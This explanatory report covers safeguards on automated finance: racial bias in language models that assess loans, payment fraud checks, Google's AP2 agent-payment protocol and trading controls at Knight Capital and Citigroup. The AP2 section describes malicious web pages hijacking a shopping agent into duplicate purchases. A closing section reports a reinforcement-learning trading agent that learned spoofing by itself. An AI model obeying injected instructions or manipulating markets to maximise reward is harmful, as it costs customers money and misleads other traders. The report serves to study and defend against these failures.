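Lenders use language models to read documents and draft assessments, so any bias in them could influence a credit decision, even though they are not a standard way to score credit risk. Researchers test for bias with applications that are identical except for one detail.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications, combining two races with three credit scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. According to the August 2025 version of the paper, eight models showed similar patterns.

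Unexplained racial gaps are much smaller among real lenders. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that known risk factors explain most of the racial gap in US mortgage refusals. Risk factors missing from the data explain at least part of the remaining 1 to 2 percentage points.

Lenders would not normally tell a model an applicant's race, so other experiments use indirect cues. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 mortgage applications that real lenders had refused. Each application had two versions, one with a neighbourhood that had a large minority population and one with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income. Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version more often. The gap was widest for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York,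 where one model refused 54.7% of applications with a Hispanic neighbourhood and 34.0% of the same applications with a white one.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in refusals, but its reasons for refusal differed by neighbourhood. When it refused both versions of a New York application, it listed "Other" for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the white-neighbourhood ones, a reason that gives an applicant little to act on. Another model listed credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history.

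Bias can also favour minorities and women, as *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found in tests of seven models, most of them from 2025, on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Details that rarely appeared in the models' written reasoning, including race and gender, changed approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Some models also favoured formal writing. In one pair of applications, a sentence about religion changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The model's explanations treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one case and as acceptable in the other.

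Attempts to remove bias through instructions had mixed results:

| Instruction | Model | Gap before | Gap after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use no bias | GPT-4 Turbo | 8.5 points | None | Bowen and colleagues |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | 5.6 points | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | 4.6 points | Agarwal and colleagues |
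| Obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | 6.8 points | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Act as a fair-lending examiner | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | 14.1 points | Agarwal and colleagues |

The instruction to obey the Act also made reasons vaguer. Minority neighbourhoods received "Other" as a reason significantly more often in 35 of 60 comparisons, up from 20. These results may not carry over to larger models. Agarwal and colleagues gave the models no credit scores, and they used a prompt format that most of the models were not trained on, which may have weakened the effect of the instructions.

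Cook and Kazinnik (2025) argue in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* that instructions may only mask bias. They adjusted the internal activity of open models to counteract the signal for race, which reduced racial gaps by a third on average and by up to 70%. A model with no visible gap may still have such a signal. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found no racial gap across 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. But when they strengthened the internal signal for race at certain points in the calculation, nearly all decisions in some tests reversed.

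The simplest precaution is to leave out data the model doesn't need, such as a neighbourhood's minority share. A lender can also run the paired test in real time. Before the lender releases a refusal that a language model influenced, software can rerun the application with a different name and no neighbourhood data, and send the case to a person if the answer changes. This takes seconds, but it detects only the influence of cues that somebody thought to vary.

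### Release, and the refusals nobody questions

The lender can also check each day's refusals as a batch before sending them. Suppose it receives 400 applications a day and normally refuses 80, give or take 16. If the income feed stops updating and refusals jump to 130, holding the notices overnight gives staff a chance to find the fault before any go out.

Once a credit decision takes effect, a wrongful refusal is much harder to notice than a bad approval. The lender records a loss when a borrower defaults, but it doesn't find out that an applicant it refused would have repaid, because that person borrows elsewhere or goes without. In the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, an earlier lending policy accepted 69% of applicants, of whom 3.3% defaulted, compared with 8.7% of all applicants. About 21% of the people it refused would therefore have defaulted, and the other 79% would have repaid.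 A 21% risk of default justifies refusal at most loan prices, but a real lender would not know that figure or which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

Running old refusals through the same model does not show whether those applicants would have defaulted. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, did this for 264 refused applicants and found none in the low-risk category. The paper treats this as evidence that the refusals were sound, but it also acknowledges that models trained only on approved applicants are built without data on how refused ones would have performed.

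A lender can get better evidence by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, provided they can afford the loan. If it approves 200 people with a score of 11%, it should expect 22 defaults and a loss of about $52,000. If only 10 default, the score is probably too high for this group, and the lender has been turning away profitable customers.

### Instant loans and automatic limit cuts

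A lender that finances purchases at an online checkout may have seconds to decide, and it may pay the shop immediately. That leaves no time to request a payslip or ask an officer. The lender can instead collect income data when the customer opens an account. It can also approve clear cases instantly and take a day over the rest, since the 30-day rule does not require an instant refusal. Some customers who have to wait will pay another way, so the lender has to weigh those lost sales against the wrongful refusals it avoids.

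Automatic cuts to existing credit limits give the customer even less chance to correct an error. The customer has not applied for anything, so they may learn of the cut only when a shop declines the card. Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty to give reasons covers some of these cuts. However, the notice can arrive after the cut has taken effect.

Cutting a credit limit can also create evidence that seems to justify the cut. A customer who owes $2,400 on a card with a $5,000 limit is using 48% of it. If the lender cuts the limit to $3,000 because of outdated income data, the customer is then using 80%, which can lower their credit score and prompt other lenders to cut the customer's limits too.

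Waiting a week before cutting the credit limit would let the lender refresh the data and contact the customer. If there is a 1 in 500 chance that the customer will spend the remaining $2,600 during that week and never repay it, the delay costs $5.20 on average. If there are signs that a thief is using the card, that loss is far more likely, so the lender should block new spending at once and contact the customer afterwards.

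## Payments: screening, delay and limits on what an agent may spend

Suppose a customer of a euro-area bank wants to send €6,000 by instant transfer to a builder she has never paid before. The account details came in an email that may not be from the builder. Once she approves the transfer, her bank has only a few seconds to stop it, so the most useful checks come before she approves it.

### The checks on one transfer

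The bank must first check that the person giving the instruction is its customer. European rules generally require two independent proofs, such as a fingerprint and the phone registered to the account. For online payments, the rules also tie each approval to one amount and one payee, so a thief who intercepts it can't redirect the money. Instant payments leave as much time for authentication as before, because the ten-second limit starts when the bank receives the order. But authentication doesn't help when a fraudster has deceived the customer into approving the payment.

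The name check also comes before approval. Under the European Union's instant payments regulation, the customer's bank asks the builder's bank whether the name and account number match. If they almost match, as when an accent is missing, her bank shows her the account holder's actual name. If they don't match, it warns her but must still let her go ahead. Her bank is not liable if she ignores the warning and the money goes to the wrong account, but it must refund her if that happens because the bank didn't check properly.

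This soft warning gives little protection when software makes the payment, because an agent could dismiss it in milliseconds. However, the regulation restricts the customer's bank and not the customer, so a company can block its own agent from making any payment where the name doesn't match. Such a block would probably have stopped the £18,400 payment in the cash-machine fraud described earlier, unless the thief had opened an account under a similar company name. The regulation also lets business customers opt out of the check for payments they submit in batches. If a company opted out years ago to spare its staff hundreds of warnings, and an agent now prepares the batches, nobody is checking the names.

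Sanctions screening has moved furthest from the payment itself. For EU asset freezes, each bank must check its own customers instead of individual instant transfers, at least once a day and again as soon as a new freeze takes effect. Staff can then spend an hour on a doubtful match without holding up a payment. But the customer's bank has to rely on the builder's bank to have checked the builder. Countries must set the maximum fine for companies that fail to check their customers at no less than 10% of annual turnover. Banks may still screen individual payments for other kinds of sanctions and for money laundering.

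The bank has only a few seconds after approval to finish the fraud score, although it can calculate much of it while the customer is still typing. Most high scores are false alarms, as shown earlier, and the bank has no time to ask anyone whether a particular one is. The builder's bank can also score the payment. It may know, for example, that the builder's account is a week old and has never held more than €200.

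If the bank still has doubts, it can do little except refuse the transfer. However, there are two ways to gain time or limit the loss:

- A customer and a bank can agree that a transfer will go out at a later time, and the ten seconds then start at that time. A company could use this to make every payment to a new payee wait a day.
- A customer can set a maximum amount per payment or per day, and the bank must refuse anything above it. The customer can change the limit at any time before placing an order, so a fraudster may talk them into raising it. An agent should not have permission to change it.

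After releasing a payment, the customer's bank waits for confirmation that the money has arrived. If none comes within ten seconds, the bank must restore the customer's balance at once. Once arrival is confirmed, a recall is only a request to send the money back.

### Delay and reimbursement in the UK

Since 30 October 2024, UK law has allowed a bank to hold an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the payer. The bank must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it, and must cover any interest or charges that result. The suspicion has to concern the particular payment, so the bank can't use this power to hold every payment to a new payee.

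Three weeks earlier, a rule had taken effect that requires payment firms to refund eligible customers whom fraudsters trick into authorising a transfer. The refund is up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms pay half each. Firms may deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who did not take enough care. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges or most payments between a customer's own accounts.

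The reimbursement rule stops payments only indirectly, by changing the costs that banks weigh. In the earlier example, a fraud costs £1,000 and wrongly stopping a good payment costs £10. A receiving bank that owed the victim nothing had no financial reason to stop a payment, however suspicious it looked. If it has to pay half the loss, it should act when the chance of fraud is above 10/510, or about 2%. The sending bank pays the other half, so it has the same threshold. The full £1,000 loss would justify acting at about 1%, so splitting it makes each bank slightly too lenient.

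The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which covers the rule's first year. APP stands for authorised push payment, a transfer that the victim approves.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value of scams over Faster Payments, the UK's instant system | 2023 average | About 21% lower, or £73 million a year |
| Scam payments per month | About 40,000 | About 35,000 |
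| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Scam payments abroad, per year | £21 million (2023) | £60 million (2025) |
| Scam payments to crypto exchanges, per year | About £59 million (2023) | About £153 million (2025) |

It is hard to tell how much of the fall the reimbursement rule caused, because it applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. Frontier Economics points out that the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut them by at most 23%. This would be expected if the rule worked, but firms with unusually high rates in one period also tend to move back towards the average in the next. The interviews are more persuasive. One firm said that the prospect of paying refunds led its chief executive to review its controls, and that it then made changes including holds on higher-risk payments. Its losses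 were about 50% below its own forecast.

The power to delay payments began in the same month, but Frontier Economics did not evaluate it. That power may therefore have caused some of the fall, and its separate effect is unknown.

Some fraud probably moved elsewhere. Scam payments abroad rose by £39 million a year, after several years with little change. Crypto scams rose by more, but that rise began before the rule, and many of those payments are already in the data behind the £73 million, so it would be wrong to subtract the crypto rise from that figure.

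Even with two banks liable for each loss, sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, and recovered nothing in 72% of them. Stopping a payment before release is still worth far more than trying to recover it afterwards. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which is less than the £73 million fall in fraud.

### The harm to honest customers

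The main objection to holding payments is that most of the people delayed have done nothing wrong. A house buyer may lose the house, and a small supplier may be unable to pay its staff. Frontier Economics found that the stronger controls had added friction in some cases, mostly for payments that banks consider risky, such as transfers abroad or to crypto exchanges. Total use of Faster Payments kept growing, but that is a crude measure of harm, since a tenant whose rent arrives three days late will still use the system next month.

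Suppose a bank handles a million payments a month, including 100 scams of £2,000 each. A one-day hold exposes half of the scams it covers and costs honest customers an average of £5 per payment. Holding every payment would therefore expose £100,000 of scams a month but cost honest customers about £5 million. The bank can reduce that cost by holding only large payments to new payees.

| Payments held | Honest payments delayed | Cost of delay | Fraud prevented |
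|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 999,900 | About £5 million | £100,000 |
| 5,000 large payments to new payees, including 60 scams | 4,940 | £24,700 | £60,000 |

The narrower hold keeps 60% of the benefit for about 0.5% of the cost. But the £5 average may be too low for the payments it delays, because urgent honest payments are often large and go to new payees. If one in 100 of the delayed payments is for a house purchase, and the delay costs each of those buyers £2,000, the total cost is almost £99,000 and the hold does more harm than good. The bank could avoid much of this cost by letting customers register a payee several days in advance, or by phoning them about the largest payments first.

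Fraudsters can also learn what triggers a hold. In the UK, the number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in low-value scams. This is consistent with fraudsters trying to stay below the banks' thresholds, although the data can't establish the cause.

### How an AI agent proves what it may buy

A name warning or a phone call works only if a person is there to respond. If an AI agent shops while the customer is asleep, the customer's decision must be recorded beforehand. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, records it in mandates, digitally signed statements of what the agent may do. Version 0.2 came out in April 2026, according to the payments company Eco, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, is now developing the protocol further.

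AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase of a pair of shoes:

1. The agent drafts what it thinks the customer wants. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model, shows her the draft. She approves it, for example with a fingerprint, which creates one signed mandate for the goods and another for the payment.
2. The agent fills a basket at the shop, and the shop signs the contents and the price.
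3. The agent adds its own signature for this basket, using a digital key that the customer's mandates name. A thief who copied the mandates but not the key could not use them.
4. The company that holds her card details compares the payment with her limits. If it fits, the company issues a payment token, a substitute for the card number that the agent can use only for this purchase.
5. The shop compares the basket with her limits, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this basket.

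| | Customer's mandate | Agent's basket | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | One named shop | The same shop | Pass |
| Goods | One pair of gold SuperShoes, women's size 9 | The same | Pass |
| Amount | Up to $200 | $199 | Pass |
| Expiry | One hour after signing | 13 seconds after signing | Pass |
| Delivery | No limit stated | Standard shipping | Not checked |
| Returns | No limit stated | Within 30 days | Not checked |

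AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions, such as text on a web page, from taking control of an agent. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires all checks to run in ordinary code. An agent limited to spending $200 on one pair of shoes at one shop cannot exceed those limits, even if a malicious web page takes control of it.

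The protection is weaker in three places. First, under AP2, agents are not supposed to reuse a mandate unless the first purchase attempt failed, but card companies may reject the duplicate and don't have to. A hijacked agent could therefore try to buy the shoes twice, for $398. The card company should record each mandate as used when it issues the token.

Second, only the shop checks the goods. The card company sees the payee and the amount but not the basket, to protect the customer's privacy. A dishonest shop could accept a basket that breaks the customer's limits, and she would have to dispute the payment afterwards, with the signed records to help prove her case.

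The third weakness is that the units are unclear. The documentation defines the maximum price in cents, so the sample's $200 appears as 20000, but a limit in another example appears as 100.50. Software that read 20000 as dollars would allow a payment of $20,000.

### A purchase that fits the mandate but not the customer's wishes

Suppose the customer had told her agent that she needed the shoes for a wedding on Saturday, but the agent left the date out of the draft and she approved it without noticing. Standard shipping will deliver the shoes on Tuesday, after the wedding. Every check still passes, because the payee, goods, price and time are all within her limits.

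AP2's standard limits on a basket cover the shop and the goods, and developers can add others, such as a delivery date. If a shop's software does not recognise an added limit, it must treat that limit as failed, and the shop can then ask the customer to approve the basket herself. This is safe, but she may be asleep, and if it happens often she gains little from having an agent.

A check would need her original request to catch the mistake in this example. The shop and the card company don't have it, because AP2 keeps her conversation with the agent private. The check would have to run on her side, in software separate from the agent that made the mistake. It could compare her request with the draft and ask about anything missing: "You mentioned Saturday. Should I buy the shoes only if they arrive by then?" A second language model could do this, though it might also misread the request. The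 best time to ask is before she signs, while she is still at the screen.

This matters less if the buyer can undo the purchase, and she can return the shoes within 30 days. Another of AP2's examples is an agent that buys two concert tickets close to the main stage for up to $1,000. "Close" has no exact meaning, and tickets are often non-refundable. For a purchase like that, the agent should get the buyer's approval for the particular seats, or at least for a list of acceptable sections.

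### The main schemes in late 2026

Visa has concentrated on identifying the agent. Visa (2025) introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, to help shops tell verified agents from malicious bots. Each agent adds its own cryptographic signature to its requests so that the shop can identify it. A verified agent can still buy the wrong thing, so Visa offers spending controls and payment tokens through a separate service. Visa reports that agents in Europe have already bought goods from independent shops, within limits that cardholders set.

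Mastercard wants agents to pay with a tokenised version of the customer's chosen card, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). If the token works only for one agent, the customer can cancel the token without replacing the card.

Stablecoins are crypto tokens designed to hold the value of an ordinary currency. With x402, a payment method from the crypto exchange Coinbase, a seller's server answers a request with a price, and the agent uses its wallet to sign a stablecoin transfer. Gong describes agents using x402 to buy data and digital services. No card network handles disputes, so the wallet has to enforce spending limits before it signs.

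| Scheme | What it establishes | Where software enforces the limits | How a customer can undo a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | What the customer allowed | At the card company and the shop | Depends on the payment method |
| Visa | Which agent is paying, and with whose card | In Visa's spending controls | Card dispute |
| Mastercard | Which card the customer chose for the agent | On the token | Card dispute |
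| x402 | That the wallet's key signed the transfer | In the wallet | Only if the seller agrees |

The schemes overlap, and a single purchase may use more than one. AP2's first version focused on cards, but Google launched it with an extension for x402 (PYMNTS, *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*). Visa's service also supports protocols from Google, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, according to S&P Global (2026). *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa, Mastercard and about two dozen other companies formed a group in August to standardise authorisation and risk management. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win.

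If so, software will often have to translate one scheme's limits into another's, and some limits may get lost. A $200 maximum is easy to carry over, but a restriction to one model of shoe isn't, because a card network normally receives data on the shop and the amount but not the goods. The software should refuse a purchase if it can't carry over every limit the customer signed.

The public evidence for these schemes consists mostly of specifications, announcements and early live purchases. Nobody can yet make a before-and-after comparison like the one for the UK's reimbursement rule. Disputes over who should bear the loss when an agent makes a mistake are also unsettled.

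### Two payments that Citigroup's own controls missed

Two errors at Citigroup show how ordinary payment controls can fail even when no fraudster or AI agent is involved. In August 2020, the bank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Because of an unusual change to the loan, staff had to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and direct the principal to an internal account. Directing it there required settings in three fields, but staff filled in only one, and Citigroup sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money as well as the interest.

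Three people had approved the payment: a contractor who entered it, a second contractor who checked it and a Citigroup manager. All three believed that the one field was enough. If each approver independently missed one error in ten, only one in 1,000 would get past all three, but the second and third approvals add almost no protection when the approvers share the same false belief. The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't show how much. The warning looked normal because the interest payment was supposed to leave the bank.

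Citigroup discovered the error the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. A court ruled in 2021 that they were entitled to it, and an appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022.

The second error began in April 2024, according to the Financial Times, when Citigroup's sanctions screening software stopped payments totalling $280 to a customer's account in Brazil. Staff cleared the payments, but they remained stuck in the system, so an employee entered them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete but didn't. A second employee also missed the mistake, and the bank credited the customer with $81 trillion. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the credit went through. Citigroup reversed the credit several hours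 later, and no money left the bank.

A simple maximum would have stopped the $81 trillion credit, which was more than 30 times the bank's total assets. It would not have stopped the Revlon payment, because a large bank has good reasons to send $900 million, including when a borrower really does repay a loan. For that payment, a real-time check would have needed at least one of these facts:

- The interest due that day was $7.8 million, less than 1% of the amount about to leave.
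- The principal was not due until 2023.
- Revlon had not sent Citigroup the money to repay it.

The bank had all three facts, but the payment software did not compare them with the amount it was about to send. The bank could also have compared the $81 trillion with the $280 that its sanctions software had stopped.

In both cases staff were using a workaround because the normal process did not fit. A bank that makes these comparisons only in its main payment screen would miss the next such error. The check has to apply at the point where money leaves the bank or reaches a customer's account, whichever screen, file or agent the instruction came from.

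## Trading: order limits, kill switches and market halts

Trading firms have used automatic controls that act at machine speed for longer than lenders or payment firms have, and regulators have published detailed accounts of how some of those controls failed. Suppose a fund's algorithm sends an order through a broker to buy 10,000 shares at $50 each. If the order is a mistake, several organisations can stop the purchase or limit the damage.

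| Control | Who runs it | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in the algorithm | The fund | Stops buying once the fund has its 10,000 shares | A bug in the algorithm can disable it |
| Pre-trade limits | The broker | Blocks orders that are too large, badly priced, too frequent or beyond the fund's credit | Lets through a harmful order of normal size |
| Price band | The exchange | Prevents trades too far from the recent price | Allows losses inside the band |
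| Kill switch | The fund, the broker or the exchange | Cancels outstanding orders | Cannot undo completed trades |
| Market-wide halt | All the exchanges together | Stops trading in every share after a large fall | Too coarse for one firm's mistake |

The broker's checks are mostly simple arithmetic. If a typing error turns the order for 10,000 shares at $50 into one for 10 million, its value rises from $500,000 to $500 million, and a $5 million limit blocks it. A 5% price collar blocks an offer to pay $55 a share. If the fund has $20 million of credit and has already used $19.8 million, the broker has to refuse even the correct $500,000 order. A limit of 100 messages a second would catch an algorithm that gets stuck placing and cancelling orders.

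Exchanges set much wider limits. For most large US shares, the price band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the share's quoted price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. All US stock exchanges stop for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless it is late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. In the European Union, each exchange sets its own mechanisms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have policies on managing volatility, on their members' kill switches and on suspending a member's access.

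### What the rules require of firms

The main US rule comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's securities markets. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, whether for customers or for themselves. These brokers must:

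- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold
- block orders that appear to have the wrong price or size, or to be duplicates
- maintain controls designed to ensure compliance with the other rules that apply to their orders
- review all these controls at least once a year, with a certificate from the chief executive.

The EU's equivalent, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017), usually called RTS 6, is more specific. It requires price collars and limits on order value, order volume and the number of messages. Each order must count towards these limits as soon as the firm sends it, so that two orders can't use the same remaining allowance. The firm must also have a throttle that disables an algorithm after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person switches the algorithm back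 on.

RTS 6 also requires a firm, before it releases an algorithm, to limit how many instruments the algorithm can trade, how many orders it can send, how many exchanges it can use and how large its positions can grow. Once the algorithm is trading, the trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor it, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its outstanding orders immediately. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, because otherwise it would have to stop all its trading to stop one faulty algorithm.

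ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) explains how the EU's securities regulator expects firms to apply these duties. The briefing, which is not binding, treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft warnings. A trader should not be able to override a hard block or get around it by splitting the order into smaller ones. If the firm still wants to send a blocked order, RTS 6 requires its risk managers to verify that particular trade and a designated person to authorise it.

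ESMA also explains why a limit on each order isn't enough. Algorithms usually split a large "parent" order into small "child" orders. Suppose the fund's 10,000-share order becomes 100 child orders of 100 shares. If a bug makes the algorithm send 10,000 child orders instead, each one is within a 1,000-share limit, but the fund buys a million shares. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total. Knight Capital did not check the running total at the point where its orders left the firm.

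### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the 2012 failure back to 2003. That year, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg was part of SMARS, the software that split Knight's parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once a parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

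In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Technicians installed it in stages from 27 July, but one technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

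At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system started sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 parent orders in about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it had to buy back. It lost over $460 million.

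Senior staff could see positions building up from the start. The positions went into an account with a $2 million limit, but reaching the limit did not stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alert, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. SMARS kept trading while they looked for the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

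Deleting Power Peg in 2003 or retesting it in 2005 could have prevented the loss. A second technician could have found the missed server in July. On the day of the loss, the first opportunity to prevent it was the email at 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened. The last dependable opportunity was at the exit from SMARS, where software could have compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. This check would have blocked the first child order that exceeded its parent, even if nobody knew about Power Peg or the missed server.

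A hard block on Knight's total position would have been slower but still very effective. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a block at $100 million would have taken effect after about 40 seconds. If losses were proportional to the size of the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million. RTS 6 now requires an alert within five seconds, but such an alert would have helped much less if staff then took five minutes to respond, because Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

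Knight's compliance staff had already reviewed its controls and concluded that they met Rule 15c3-5. The review listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without checking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) said was the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule.

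### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading business had many of the controls that Knight lacked, and they stopped most of a far larger error. On a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the basket's dollar value and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

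The table shows how the basket moved through Citigroup's systems. The rounded figures come from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave.

| What happened to the orders | Number of share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped them at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
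| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing stopped them until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion of shares because the algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day. One European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

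The trader had looked at a field that normally shows the basket's value. An outside data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England body that supervises the soundness of large firms, reports that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click. One of them should have shown that the basket exceeded $100 million, but with the feed down it showed only that the software could not find the value. A final box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

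A control could first have worked when the price feed failed. The software should have left the basket unvalued, or stopped, instead of showing a plausible number. The next control could have been a hard block on the total value of a basket, which both regulators consider the primary protection against this kind of error. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the bank had not introduced it in London.

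A limit can be too loose to catch an error. The intended basket averaged about $166,000 per share order, but the hard block on each order was $2 billion, or 12,000 times as much. Citigroup later cut the block on each order to $250 million and added a $4 billion block on whole baskets. The basket block would have stopped this error, but it would still let a trader sell $3 billion by mistake. A tighter check could compare the sale with the exposure it was meant to hedge. The trader expected the client's trade to expose the desk to about $1.1 billion, so the hedge should not have been larger than that. The software could have made this comparison only if someone had already entered the client's trade correctly.

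Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had loosened this limit from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it until after the error. The control suspended only eight of the orders. *Market Access Rule*, a set of findings from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes a similar weakness at firms that do not ensure temporary changes to credit and capital limits expire.

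The alerts came quickly but did not stop the order. The trading system raised 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the team covering for it did not pass them on. Its members were telephoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A third team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent an email about the other eight 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader found the mistake by chance at 9:07 while checking the desk's positions, and cancelled the basket by 9:10:30 after several attempts.

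In 2024, the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. ESMA recommends that traders have to do something active to dismiss soft warnings such as this pop-up, for example by entering the order's details again. Retyping the dollar value would probably have exposed this error, whereas a list of 711 warnings encourages people to click through it.

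### Orders of normal size that still do harm

Knight and Citigroup sent far more orders than they intended, and a limit on size or quantity can catch that. AI systems can also produce harmful orders that are well within every limit.

Software can learn to manipulate a market without anyone intending it. A trading agent trained by reinforcement learning tries different actions and receives a reward, usually profit, for those that work. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd placed such an agent in a simulated stock market, where it discovered by itself that spoofing was the most profitable strategy available.

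Suppose an agent wants to sell 1,000 shares priced at $20. It places five orders to buy 2,000 shares each at $19.95. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their offers to $20.03. The agent sells its shares for an extra $30 in total and cancels the five orders. Ordinary pre-trade limits let all five through because each is worth less than $40,000, has a reasonable price and uses only one unit of credit or message allowance at a time. Repeating the trick 1,000 times a day would bring in an extra $30,000.

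The rules allow much slower checks for manipulation than for order size. RTS 6 requires an automated surveillance system but allows its alerts to arrive at the start of the next trading day. By then, an agent could have misled other traders many times. Checking the agent's history of cancelled orders before each new order would be faster, but it could also block honest market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell and cancel most of their orders when prices move.

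Byrd tried to prevent the behaviour during training instead. He trained a second model to recognise spoofing and used it to lower the agent's reward for actions that resembled spoofing. The agent stopped spoofing and remained profitable, though less so. This worked in a simulation where Byrd could supply clear examples of spoofing. A detector may miss forms of manipulation that its training examples did not include.

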